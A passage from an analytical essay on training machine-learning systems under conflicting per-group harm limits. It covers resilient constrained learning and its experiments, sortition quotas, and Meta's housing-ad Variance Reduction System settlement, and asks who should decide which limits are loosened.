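3. Adjust each multiplier: λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η_λ(C_i(π) − b_i − u_i)).

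Here η_u and η_λ are step sizes. The relaxation rises while the multiplier is above the marginal cost and falls while the multiplier is below it. The multiplier now responds to the excess over the loosened limit. If C's harm stays above that limit, its multiplier rises, and then its relaxation rises too, which shrinks the excess. In the running example with α = 1, all values stop changing once C's multiplier and relaxation are both 0.93 and its harm is 6.93 percent.

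The extra computation is small, since the second step needs only one number per group. But a positive relaxation doesn't prove that the limits conflict, because the relaxations respond to any lasting excess, whatever its cause. If a neural network gets stuck at a poor policy, the relaxations settle at the amounts by which that policy exceeds the limits, even if a better policy could meet them.

The multipliers can sometimes prove that the limits conflict. At α = 10 they are 6.43, 6.63 and 6.93. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, which form an infeasibility certificate because all three are below 0.4. At α = 1 the weights are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, which do not form a certificate because 0.47 is above 0.4. Any α above 2 would yield a certificate in this example, so a company that also wants to know whether its limits conflict has a reason to start with a large α.

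### Assumptions and guarantee

Hounie and colleagues state their theory for supervised learning, where a model minimises an expected loss while other expected losses stay below limits. They bound the gap between two values, each of which adds the relaxation cost to the main loss. P is the best value that any function in a broad, convex class could achieve on the true data. D is the value of the Lagrangian problem that developers can actually pose, with a particular network and N samples for each loss. The theorem makes five assumptions:

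- The best achievable loss is a convex function of the relaxations.
- Some finite relaxation lets some function meet every limit with room to spare.
- The losses are Lipschitz continuous with a constant M, so that a small change in the output changes a loss by at most M times as much.
- The network can come within an average distance ν of every function in the class.
- Every average over the samples is within ξ of the true expected loss with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for all settings of the network at once.

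With m limits and a probability of at least 1 − (3m + 2)δ, then,

|P − D| ≤ h(u* + Mν) − h(u*) + Mν + (1 + Δ)ξ,

where u* is the ideal relaxation, Mν is added to each of its entries, and Δ is the largest sum of the optimal multipliers in the two versions of the problem, with true and with sampled losses.

The second assumption replaces Slater's condition for the original limits and is much weaker, because the limits may be relaxed as much as necessary. This is the method's main theoretical advantage when limits might conflict. The first assumption holds if the losses are convex functions of the model's output. It can also hold for other losses if no single input has positive probability and the class allows different functions to be combined on different parts of the input space.

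More groups weaken the bound in three ways. With 1,000 groups, δ must be about 0.000017 to keep the total failure probability at 5 percent. Δ includes a sum of multipliers over the groups. With the quadratic cost, the first two terms of the bound are αMν Σ_i u_i* + (α/2)m(Mν)², which also grows with the number of groups, m.

The theorem compares the values of two problems. It does not guarantee that the three updates solve the problem they are applied to, or that the final network keeps each group's harm below its loosened limit. Hounie and colleagues cite earlier results showing that this kind of training converges if gradient descent solves the first step well enough. That condition is often plausible for large networks but hard to verify.

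### Federated learning: small gains for most, large losses for a few

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals or phone users, train a shared model without pooling their data. Hounie and colleagues simulated 100 clients and required that no client's loss exceed the average by more than 0.1. They used two image datasets with ten classes each, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). In each dataset, they made three classes rare by keeping only 10 or 20 percent of those classes' training images, then divided the images unevenly among the clients. They compared strict limits with resilient ones, for which the cost of loosening was the sum of the squared relaxations.

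They ranked the clients by accuracy on test images under each version, then compared clients of the same rank across versions.

| Images, share of rare classes kept | Ranks that improved | Largest gain (points) | Largest loss (points) | Average accuracy, strict and resilient | Gap between best and worst client, strict and resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 | 81.5, 81.5 | 35.8, 46.4 |
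| CIFAR-10, 20% | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 | 82.4, 82.6 | 32.0, 41.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 | 92.6, 93.4 | 28.6, 50.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20% | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 | 93.8, 94.4 | 28.6, 45.8 |

Most ranks gained a little accuracy and a few lost a lot. Average accuracy rose by at most 0.8 points, while the gap between the best and worst client widened by 9 to 22 points. Because the comparison is between ranks rather than individual clients, it does not show that 94 of the 100 clients were better off, or which clients lost accuracy.

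The losses probably fell mainly on the clients whose limits were loosened the most. On CIFAR-10, these were clients with a high share of images from the rare classes. The common classes dominate the average, so serving these clients well lowers average performance the most. Hounie and colleagues present this pattern of loosening as intended, since they think the method should sacrifice outliers for the majority. If the clients were groups of people and the limits protected them from harm, the same outcome would need a much stronger justification.

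On test images, however, some outlier clients exceeded their limits by more under strict training. Hounie and colleagues attribute this partly to poor generalisation. They suggest that a model forced to meet very tight limits on its training data may fit patterns that do not recur in new data.

The outcome also depended on the form of the cost. In the Fashion-MNIST test with 10 percent of the rare images, replacing the sum of squares with the largest single relaxation narrowed the gap between the best and worst client from 50.6 points to 28.1, about the same as under strict limits. Average accuracy fell from 93.4 to 92.7 percent. The choice of cost therefore affects how losses are divided, even when developers make it for mathematical convenience.

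In a second set of experiments, the limits capped a classifier's loss on images that were rotated, shifted or rescaled. The method loosened the limits much less for changes that matched variations in the data than for those that did not. On randomly shifted handwritten digits, the resilient version classified 95.2 percent correctly, compared with 93.7 percent with strict limits and 94.6 percent with none. This is good evidence that the method can correct badly chosen limits, but those limits were only guesses about what would improve accuracy. Unlike loosening a wrong guess, which has no drawback, loosening a harm limit exposes a group to harm that someone had decided to prevent.

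### Resilient reinforcement learning

In *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024) extend the approach to constrained Markov decision processes. They require each of m utilities to stay above a threshold and write a relaxation as a negative number. If we count lost utility as harm and reverse the sign of the relaxation, we get the notation used here, C_i(π) ≤ b_i + u_i with u_i ≥ 0.

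Hounie and colleagues have to assume that the best achievable loss is convex in the relaxations. For decision processes, Ding and colleagues prove the corresponding property, that R* is concave, using occupancy measures. They also show that the optimal multipliers are bounded even if the original limits conflict. Take any policy π° and relaxations u° that leave every group at least c below its loosened limit. Then each optimal multiplier is at most

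C_h = [R(π*) − h(u*) − R(π°) + h(u°)] / c,

where π* and u* are the best policy and relaxations. The bound has the same form as the ceiling for compatible limits, except that generous relaxations now provide the room. With many conflicting limits, C_h can itself grow with m, because h(u°) adds up the cost of relaxing each one.

The paper's first algorithm, ResPG-PD, applies the three updates with small steps and keeps the multipliers below 2C_h. The paper bounds two quantities after T rounds: the average shortfall in reward minus relaxation cost, and the sum over all groups of the average excess above the loosened limits. For a given C_h, both bounds grow in proportion to the number of groups, m, and shrink as 1/√T, so ten times as many groups need a hundred times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Neither bound depends on the number of states. The second bound limits only the total excess,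 so one group could account for all of it.

This guarantee covers averages over the run, and individual policies may still oscillate. The second algorithm, ResOPG-PD, uses optimistic updates, and its latest policy and relaxations converge to an optimal solution. Coming within ε of the best value takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The proof requires a strongly convex cost, a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability, and a unique optimal distribution over states. It also limits the step size. As the number of groups m grows, the largest permitted step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, which slows convergence. Both guarantees assume exact values for each policy's expected rewards and harms. Ding and colleagues leave sampled data and neural networks to future work.

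The robot-monitoring test has limits that can each be met alone but not together. A robot moves between three places and earns reward for time at S0. Later steps count for less, so the total time is worth 10 units, of which the robot must spend at least 7 at S1 and at least 7.5 at S2. If time away from a place counts as harm to it, the harm limits are 3 for S1 and 2.5 for S2. The robot can meet either limit by going to that place and staying there. But it cannot be at both places at once, so the two harms sum to at least 10, while the limits sum to 5.5.

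With a quadratic cost, both algorithms loosened both limits, one more than the other, and raising the cost led to smaller relaxations. ResPG-PD kept oscillating in this test, while ResOPG-PD settled. In a larger version, the robot moved on a grid of 100 cells and had to monitor three circular areas. Without relaxation, the optimistic algorithm produced a policy that did not monitor S0, as one would expect when growing multipliers outweigh the reward. With relaxation, the robot divided its time among the three areas.

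Ding and colleagues also ran both algorithms on a randomly generated problem with 20 states, five actions and one requirement. The requirement was 8, but no policy could achieve more than 5.56. They computed the best possible trade-off separately to check the results. ResOPG-PD converged to it with all three penalties they tried for loosening the requirement. ResPG-PD did so with the two higher penalties and oscillated with the lowest. None of the tests had more than two limits, so they give little evidence of how the algorithms behave with hundreds of groups.

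### One limit for every training example

The largest numbers of limits appear in work that treats each training example as its own group. *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025) drops the main objective and requires only that the model's loss on every example stay below ε, which means 50,000 limits for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the loss can stay high on some examples if it is low on others.

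If no model can meet all the limits, the resilient version chooses the model that minimizes (α/2) Σ_i u_i². Loosening a limit brings no reward, so the relaxations u_i are zero whenever the limits are compatible, and α doesn't affect which model is best. This is the sum-of-squares rule from the previous section, applied to examples instead of groups.

Ramirez and colleagues also show that training does not need to store the relaxations. For a given model and set of multipliers, the best relaxation is u_i = λ_i/α. Substituting it leaves the ordinary Lagrangian minus (1/2α) Σ_i λ_i², a penalty on large multipliers. Resilient learning with a quadratic cost is therefore the same method as regularising the multipliers, the repair described earlier that loosens limits implicitly. In the running example, ν = 1 and α = 1 give identical harms. In practice, the resilient version differs by making the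 cost and the relaxations explicit, so developers can report them.

To test limits that are impossible to meet, they trained a network to predict age from photographs of faces and set ε to zero. The data contain duplicate photographs labelled with different ages, so no model can predict every age exactly. Errors are squared and in normalised units.

| Training method | Average error, training data | Largest error, training data | Average error, test data | Largest error, test data |
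|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (average loss) | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 11.11 |
| Strict limits | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 12.39 |
| Resilient, α = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 10.91 |
| Resilient, α = 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 11.42 |
| Resilient, α = 0.0001 | 0.06 | 2.58 | 0.37 | 10.78 |

With strict limits on every example, the largest training error was higher than with ordinary training, although such limits are supposed to prevent large errors. Ramirez and colleagues attribute this to multipliers that grow indefinitely and destabilise training. The resilient versions avoided the problem, but their largest training error ranged from 0.30 to 2.58 depending on α, although the choice of α should not matter in theory. The differences must come from how training proceeds, and the researchers acknowledge that finding a good α can take extensive tuning. The largest error on test data hardly changed,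 so a limit on every person in the training data gave little extra protection to the worst-served people outside it.

Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, use the same relaxation for limits inside a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, which processes text in a series of layers. They require each layer to reduce the expected loss by a fixed fraction from the layer before. Because a network may not be able to do this at every layer, they loosen the limits at a quadratic cost. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model this way and used GPT-5 to compare its answers with those of a model trained without the limits. GPT-5 chose the two models' answers equally often on clean inputs, and the constrained model's answers 70 percent of the time on noisy inputs. These comparisons show the benefit of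 having the limits, not of relaxing them. The limits also apply to layers, which, unlike groups of people, have no interests that loosening a limit could harm.

### Loosening most where protection is expensive

The equilibrium loosens a limit most when meeting it would sacrifice the most reward. Hounie and colleagues consider this a natural choice, and it is for limits that are means to better performance. For harm limits, however, it makes a group's protection depend on how much reward serving that group earns. C gets the largest relaxation in the running example only because answers in its style earn 5 instead of 8 or 10. If they earned nothing, C's relaxation at α = 1 would rise from 0.93 to 1.27 points, although the harm to each reader and the number of readers would be the same. Serving groups that are small, poor or badly represented in the data often sacrifices the most reward.

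One reply is that a convex cost limits how much harm any one group bears. At α = 1, further harm to C adds to the cost at a rate of 0.93 per point, compared with 0.43 for A, so the method gives more weight to the group that has lost more. A larger α narrows the differences further: C's relaxation exceeds A's by 0.5/α, which is 0.05 points at α = 10.

Developers can also set a different penalty for loosening each group's limit. Multiplying C's penalty by four protects C better than the other groups. To loosen all three limits equally at α = 1, the company would have to multiply B's penalty by 1.3 and C's by 1.75. But these factors depend on the rewards, so the company could not have found them without solving the problem first. Equal penalties look neutral when they are announced but turn out to loosen some groups' limits more than others, so it matters who sets the penalties and whether that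 person sees the resulting harms before the system is released.

### Loosening limits that could have been met

A more basic objection is that the method can loosen limits that do not conflict. Suppose the company raised every limit to 8 percent, which it can comfortably meet. The best policy within those limits would earn a reward of 8.6. With the quadratic cost at α = 1, the method would still allow harm of 8.2 percent for B and 8.5 percent for C, because this raises the reward to 8.89. The first small relaxation adds almost nothing to a quadratic cost, so at the equilibrium a limit stays unchanged only if keeping it does not reduce the reward. A developer who adopts the method in case the limits conflict therefore gives up some protection even when they do not.

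Hounie and colleagues can reply that a suitable cost keeps the relaxations of feasible limits as small as the developer likes. Setting α = 50, for example, would reduce C's relaxation to 0.01 points. They also point out that a little slack can be necessary when limits are estimated from data. In an example with four candidate models and two constraints, the best model meets both constraints exactly. However large the sample, sampling error almost always makes this model appear to break one of them, so a strict method rejects it. A fixed relaxation that is too large admits a model that truly violates a constraint. With a quadratic cost and enough samples N, their method picks the right model with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−0.08N). This argument justifies relaxations about the size of the sampling error, but not the larger ones that a low cost produces.

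A different cost removes most of the problem. Suppose that each relaxation costs

γu_i + (α/2)u_i².

The cost function now has slope γ at zero relaxation, so a limit is loosened only if its multiplier exceeds γ. With limits of 8 percent, the multipliers are 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C, so γ = 1 leaves all three limits in place. With the original limits of 6 percent and α = 1, the relaxations are still 0.43, 0.63 and 0.93, because γ adds the same amount to every multiplier. At α = 0.25 they become 0, 0.4 and 1.6, which sum to exactly the 2 points that feasibility requires. The function satisfies all of Hounie and colleagues' conditions for a relaxation cost. But γ is difficult to choose because it must be at least as large as any multiplier that compatible limits can produce, and those multipliers can be very large when the limits are barely feasible. Developers who can run a feasibility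 test first may prefer to keep the original limits if the test succeeds and use resilient training only if it fails.

### Linear costs and fixed penalties

Since the cost rises with every relaxation, the best relaxation for a given policy is the smallest one that lets the policy meet the loosened limit, max(0, C_i(π) − b_i). Substituting this for u_i removes the relaxations from the problem and leaves the reward minus a penalty on excess harm. If the cost is linear, Σ_i γ_i u_i, the penalty has a fixed weight for each group. Pandit and colleagues use this objective for one limit. Developers also get this objective when they cap each multiplier at γ_i.

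As with those caps, C's harm then jumps at a weight of 0.5. Lowering every group's weight from 0.51 to 0.49 raises C's harm from 8 to 10 percent, whereas the same change in α under the quadratic cost raises it by about 0.02 percentage points. The advantage over fixed penalties therefore comes entirely from the curvature of the cost. Developers still have to choose α without knowing how much harm will result, but a small mistake changes the harm only slightly.

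If the problem is equivalent to a penalty on excess harm, one could train on that penalty directly, without multipliers. Ramirez and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Their resilient method classified 92 to 93 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 87 to 88 percent for direct training on the penalty. Both methods have the same ideal solution, so the multipliers seem to help training find a better network.

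The evidence that curvature helps in practice is weaker, because a linear cost performed about as well in the experiments by Hounie and colleagues. In their Fashion-MNIST federated test, the plain sum of the relaxations gave an average accuracy of 93.3 percent and a gap of 49.5 points between the best and worst client, while the sum of squares gave 93.4 percent and 50.6 points. In their tests with rotated, shifted and rescaled clothing images, the plain sum was slightly more accurate on average. They note that even with a linear cost, their algorithm can reach different solutions from ordinary penalty training.

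## Who should choose which limits give way

The relaxation cost is one of several settings that determine which group bears the excess harm when limits conflict. In the running example, each of these settings can change C's harm by more than a percentage point, even though they look like engineering details.

| Setting | C's harm (percent) | Who sets it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on multipliers | 6.67 with a high cap on their sum, 8 with a high cap on each | The engineer who keeps training stable |
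| Units of harm | 6.67 if the company minimises squared percentage points, 7.96 if it minimises squared numbers of readers and C is the small group | Whoever writes the harm measure |
| Rank order | 6 if C comes first, 8 if it comes last | Whoever lists the limits in the code |
| Relaxation cost | 6.69 at α = 10, 8 at α = 0.25 | The engineer who tunes α |
| Stopping or continuing | 10 if training stops and an old stream in A's style stays in use, 6.67 if it continues with equal relaxations | The author of the training program |

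These outcomes can happen without anyone intending them. An engineer who tunes α usually watches reward and training stability, and may never see the harm to each group. The effects can be large, as in the federated-learning experiment, where most clients gained slightly and a few lost a lot.

### Developers, regulators, groups and voters

There are practical reasons to let the developer choose: it has the data, can compute the harms under every option, and can act at once. But it also earns the reward. In the running example, it earns 8.2 if C bears the whole excess and 7.67 if the limits are relaxed equally, so it gains 7 percent by putting the excess on C. The developer could try to remove this temptation by fixing a rule before it knows which group will lose. Such a rule would be impartial in intention but, as with equal penalties, may have effects that nobody would have approved.

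A regulator or court gains nothing from the reward, can hold competing companies to the same rule, and gives the affected groups somewhere to complain. But it works slowly and depends on the company for its figures. It also tends to protect the groups that the law names, which may not include the group harmed most.

The affected groups have a different kind of claim to choose, since they bear the harm and know best how serious it is. One option is to let each group veto any loosening of its own limit. But when the limits conflict, every policy breaks at least one of them, so if every group uses its veto, no policy is left. Giving a veto to C alone has the same effect as ranking C first.

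Bargaining avoids the deadlock but favors groups with better alternatives to a deal. The best-known formal model, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the outcome with the largest product of the groups' gains over what they would get without a deal. If all three groups would face 10 percent harm without a deal, the result is 6.67 percent each. If A's readers could instead switch to another publisher whose answers harm them only 5 percent of the time, the gains are 5 − C_A for A, 10 − C_B for B and 10 − C_C for C, which sum to 5 points under every policy. Their product is largest when they are equal, at 1.67 points each. A therefore ends at 3.33 percent, well below its limit, and B and C end at 8.33 percent. Each group also needs a representative, which is hard to arrange for 1,024 intersectional groups.

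The remaining option is to let a representative body or a vote decide. Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for using it when people disagree about how a model should behave. A survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), describes the task as finding "fair principles for incorporating the diversity of values people actually hold". It also reports that researchers have used the theory's axioms, which are properties a good voting rule should have, to identify when alignment methods violate them.

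The methods in that survey start from people's judgments of particular answers, whereas a vote on harm limits would be about how harm is distributed across groups. Latham and Moharrami's 2026 method for language models includes a welfare floor for a protected group but takes the level of the floor as given. Experiments such as Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI have used public input to align a language model. But public support for a general rule, such as that a model should not harm any group, would not resolve the company's conflict.

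Majority voting has a well-known weakness that this conflict brings out. Suppose each group has one vote and always prefers less harm to itself:

| Proposal | Harm to A, B, C (percent) | Loses to | Groups in favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67, 6.67, 6.67 | Proposal 2 | A and B |
| 2 | 6, 6, 8 | Proposal 3 | A and C |
| 3 | 5, 8, 7 | Proposal 1 | B and C |

Every proposal loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Voters with no stake in the result might break the cycle by judging the proposals on fairness. This is a reason to give the choice to a body that also includes outsiders, such as a citizens' assembly.

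### Quotas for citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. According to *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024), more than 40 organisations run such assemblies in over 25 countries. Choosing the members can itself produce a conflict between limits for many groups, and organisers have experience handling it.

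*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes the usual procedure for selecting a panel. Organisers invite a large random sample of people, and those willing to take part form a pool of volunteers. Some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more often than others, so the organisers set quotas. For example, they may require that 20 to 23 of 100 members have a college degree and exactly 50 are female. An algorithm then randomly selects one of the possible panels that satisfy all the quotas.

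Quotas that are easy to meet one at a time can conflict. Suppose a panel of 40 must have 19 to 21 women and at least 24 people without a degree, but only two of the women in the pool have no degree. A panel with 19 women then has at most 2 + 21 = 23 members without a degree. Lowering either the minimum for women to 18 or the minimum for people without a degree to 23 would solve the problem. Each change moves one quota by one seat, so a program that looks for the smallest change could return either. The organisers could also invite more people, which might make both quotas achievable.

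With sortition software, people decide which quotas to loosen. newDemocracy's *Stratified Random Selection Tool* may not find a valid sample for a given pool and set of quotas, and it notifies the user when this happens. The Sortition Foundation's *sortition-algorithms*, a library for the same task, returns a success indicator along with the panels and any messages. Organisers supply the quotas and, as *Maximally Random Sortition* notes, already have to justify them.

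Organisers make some of the choice earlier, when they decide which groups get a quota. Quotas for every combination of characteristics can be too many to meet together, so organisers may set them for only some combinations. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* gives the example of joint quotas for gender and race and separate quotas for income. A panel that meets these quotas could match the population on race, gender and income and still include no poor women from a racial minority. Leaving groups out makes the quotas easier to meet, in the same way that testing only broad groups hides conflicts between harm limits.

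A lottery is a reasonable way to break a tie like the one between the two repairs. The philosophers Dowlen and Stone, whom *Maximally Random Sortition* cites, value random choice because it keeps illicit reasons out of a decision between equally acceptable options. One quota has to give way completely when a seat cannot be divided, but harm can often be divided among groups. A lottery would then leave one group at 8 percent when a mixed stream could keep all three at 6.67 percent.

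Conflicting quotas are also less serious than conflicting harm limits. A panel that is one seat short on a quota probably does little harm to anyone, and organisers can usually pause to recruit more people.

### Housing advertisements on Meta's platforms

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) is a case where a company and a government agreed on limits for a large learning system. The case shows who chose the numbers and what that choice left out. It does not include a proven conflict between limits, since Meta met its targets for sex and race together.

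In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated against users. Meta denied liability and settled the same day. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to reduce the difference between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. The agreement calls this difference variance. It is half the sum of the absolute gaps between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on someone's screen. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40 percent of the impressions, the variance is

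½ (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10 percent.

Reinforcement learning controls each ad's bid for a slot. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's design, which has one controller for sex and another for estimated race. For each possible viewer, a controller receives a summary of the person's activity that excludes their sex and race, along with the direction in which the ad's audience is currently skewed. During training, it gains reward when impressions go to an underserved group and loses reward when they go to an overserved one. Meta uses the 10 percent threshold to evaluate the results, not to train the controllers, so the VRS is not a constrained Markov decision process and has no multipliers of the kind described earlier.

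Each controller votes on whether to raise the ad's bid. A fixed rule gives the votes equal weight and makes no adjustment if they tie. With two controllers, every disagreement is a tie, so the system does not adjust the bid when showing an ad to someone would improve the balance by sex but worsen it by race. Timmaraju and colleagues tried other voting rules and kept this one because it worked best in practice. The trade-off between the two characteristics was therefore an engineering choice, which the settlement left to Meta.

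The targets were negotiated. They are the shares of housing ads that must stay within a variance of 10 or 5 percent, and they rose in stages during 2023. The table lists the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the May to August 2024 results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Measure | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
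|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The targets for race are looser throughout. During the negotiations, Meta had to report the system's performance to the government every month, and the system performed worse on race. In a two-week live test of the stronger version, which can also lower bids, the share of ads above 10 percent variance fell by 76 percent for sex but only 54 percent for race. The parties probably set the targets according to what the system could achieve, which may differ from what a fair limit would require.

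Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results and found no difference from Meta's figures. It had also verified compliance in the four earlier periods. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match is stronger evidence that Meta's calculations were correct than that its data were. Guidehouse separately tested parts of the process on an artificial dataset with 10,000 ads.

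Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran a more independent test. They bought 36 pairs of ads, identical except that they declared one ad in each pair as housing, which turns the VRS on. In the 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, it was always above 10 percent without the VRS. With the VRS, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. This reduction is large, even though they had to estimate the eligible shares from the average delivery of the VRS ads, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were.

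The VRS lowered variance, but on average its ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people and cost 12 percent more per person reached. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both of the groups compared saw the ad less. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap closes without helping anyone. The targets allow it because they do not require the total number of impressions to stay the same. The lost reach and higher cost also seem to have been avoidable, since when the researchers instead split an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost.

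The targets have another gap because they count all ads equally, regardless of size. From December 2023, up to 19 percent of ads could exceed a variance of 10 percent by race. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target even if most impressions came from ads that exceeded the 10 percent variance. Imana and colleagues describe this as possible under the terms but present no evidence that Meta has done it.

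Some groups got no limit. The Fair Housing Act also covers colour, religion, disability, familial status and national origin. Ebadolahi (2025), writing for the advocacy group Upturn in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the VRS protects nobody on the basis of disability or national origin and does not cover combinations such as race with sex. Ebadolahi also wants goals that do not depend on past ad delivery. The settlement weights each eligible user by the number of ads that person saw in the previous 30 days, so a group that Meta already shows fewer ads has a lower baseline.

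Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement sets no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, its variance by race stayed above 10 percent for all three audiences. They tested only one ad, but the result suggests that binding targets made a difference for housing ads.

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Meta's obligations under the settlement run only for its term, so they were due to end on that date unless the parties extended them. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, updated in November 2025, has no entry after January 2023, so nobody had filed to end or extend the agreement by the time of that update. The Justice Department's page about the case, dated January 2025,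 lists five verification reports covering the period up to August 2024. Five more four-month periods followed before the term was due to end. The published results therefore show compliance for the first half of the term, but not how Meta's system performs now.

### Continuing automatically or returning the conflict to people

When limits conflict, a training program can either loosen them by a preset rule, as resilient learning does, or stop and return the problem to a person. Stopping ensures that someone looks at the conflict, and that person may see a solution outside the program's options. For example, separate streams for the three groups would remove the conflict instead of dividing the harm. Automatic relaxation is faster, but people may not notice that there was a choice to make.

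Delay can favor some groups over others. Suppose the company already publishes its whole stream in A's style, so that B and C face 10 percent harm and A faces none. Relaxing the limits equally would immediately bring all three groups to 6.67 percent. While a committee deliberates, B and C each face 3.33 points more harm than under that compromise, and A faces 6.67 points less. A therefore has a reason to prolong the discussion. If the company had not yet published anything, a delay would harm no readers, though they would go without the answers.

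Either approach can also respond to a conflict that does not exist. So before people decide which group's limit to loosen, they should ask for an infeasibility certificate, or at least evidence that more data and a larger model would not help.

A company can combine the two approaches by approving a range in advance. It might let training loosen any limit by up to 0.7 points for three months, and require training to stop if that is not enough. Equal relaxations of 0.67 points would be within this range. The quadratic cost at α = 1 would exceed it by loosening C's limit by 0.93 points, so the company would have to decide whether to accept that.

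The settlement with Meta used deadlines in a similar way. If the parties had not agreed on targets by the end of 2022, the agreement would have become void and both sides would have returned to their earlier legal positions. They needed slightly longer, so the court gave them until January 9. The known fallback probably helped, because neither side could gain by waiting indefinitely. Enforcement was slower. If Meta missed one target, it had to explain why and how it would fix the problem. The dispute procedure began only after two missed periods in a row, and the government then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. About ten months could pass between the start of the first missed period and a hearing, and the system could keep running throughout.

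### Asking for a stricter limit

If groups know how the company will loosen conflicting limits, they can take this into account when they ask for one. Suppose the company minimises the largest relaxation. The harms sum to 20 under every policy, so as long as the limits conflict and all three styles remain in use, group i ends up with

C_i = b_i + (20 − b_A − b_B − b_C) / 3.

A group that asks for a limit one point lower reduces its own harm by two thirds of a point and raises the harm to each of the others by a third of a point. The table shows what happens if C asks for a limit of 3 percent instead of 6, while A and B keep theirs.

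| Rule for loosening | C's harm with a limit of 6 | C's harm with a limit of 3 | Harm to A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest relaxation, in points | 6.67 | 4.67 | 7.67, 7.67 |
| Smallest largest relaxation, as a fraction of the limit | 6.67 | 4 | 8, 8 |
| Quadratic relaxation cost, α = 1 | 6.93 | 4.93 | 7.43, 7.63 |
| C ranked first, A and B equal | 6 | 3 | 8.5, 8.5 |
| Smallest plain sum, ties broken by reward | 8 | 8 | 6, 6 |

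Under the first four rules, C gains by exaggerating. Measuring the loosening as a fraction of each limit protects groups that really need strict limits, but it also rewards exaggeration more than measuring it in percentage points does. If every group reasons this way under the first rule, all three ask for a limit of zero and end at 6.67 percent each, where they started. Nobody can then tell from the limits which group needs the most protection, and a group that states its needs honestly does worse than the rest.

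The plain sum appears immune only because C's style earns the least. If A asked for 3 percent instead, the stream would be 0.7 in A's style and 0.3 in B's. A's harm would fall from 6 to 3 percent, B's would rise to 7 and C's to 10, and the reward would rise from 8.2 to 9.4. A company that uses this rule could therefore earn more by giving its most profitable group a stricter limit, and describe the change as extra protection.

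If the process stops when limits conflict, a group that benefits from the current system has an incentive to demand a limit that nobody can meet, because that keeps the system as it is.

*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), a paper on selecting citizens' assemblies, calls a selection algorithm manipulation-robust to the extent that it restricts how much people can raise their chance of selection by misreporting. For harm limits, we can similarly measure how far a group's harm falls when it asks for a limit one point stricter. In the running example, it falls by 0.67 points when all limits are loosened equally, and by a full point for a group whose limit has first priority.

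The company could bring the number down to zero by minimising the largest harm instead of the largest excess. Everyone would then face 6.67 percent whatever they asked for. But this also ignores honest reasons for different limits, such as when the same bad answer loses one group money and harms another's health. A less drastic remedy is for one body to set all the limits on a common scale, with evidence for each, before anyone knows whether they conflict. Groups could still exaggerate the evidence, though this is harder than naming a lower number.

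### What a decision record should contain

A written record lets the affected groups see what they have lost and why, and gives them something to challenge. The settlement with Meta covers part of what such a record needs: the parties, the targets, a reviewer, regular reports and an end date. It does not compare alternatives or state how many people in each group would see an ad under each one. That comparison might have exposed the levelling down before Meta deployed the system.

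For the running example, a complete record could be as short as this. The choice and the panel are invented for illustration.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict set | The 6 percent limits for A, B and C. The harms sum to 20 under every policy and the limits to 18. Any two of the limits can be met. |
| Option 1: equal relaxations | Harm of 6.67, 6.67 and 6.67 percent; reward 7.67 |
| Option 2: C bears the excess | Harm of 6, 6 and 8 percent; reward 8.2 |
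| Option 3: C ranked first | Harm of 7, 7 and 6 percent; reward 7.4 |
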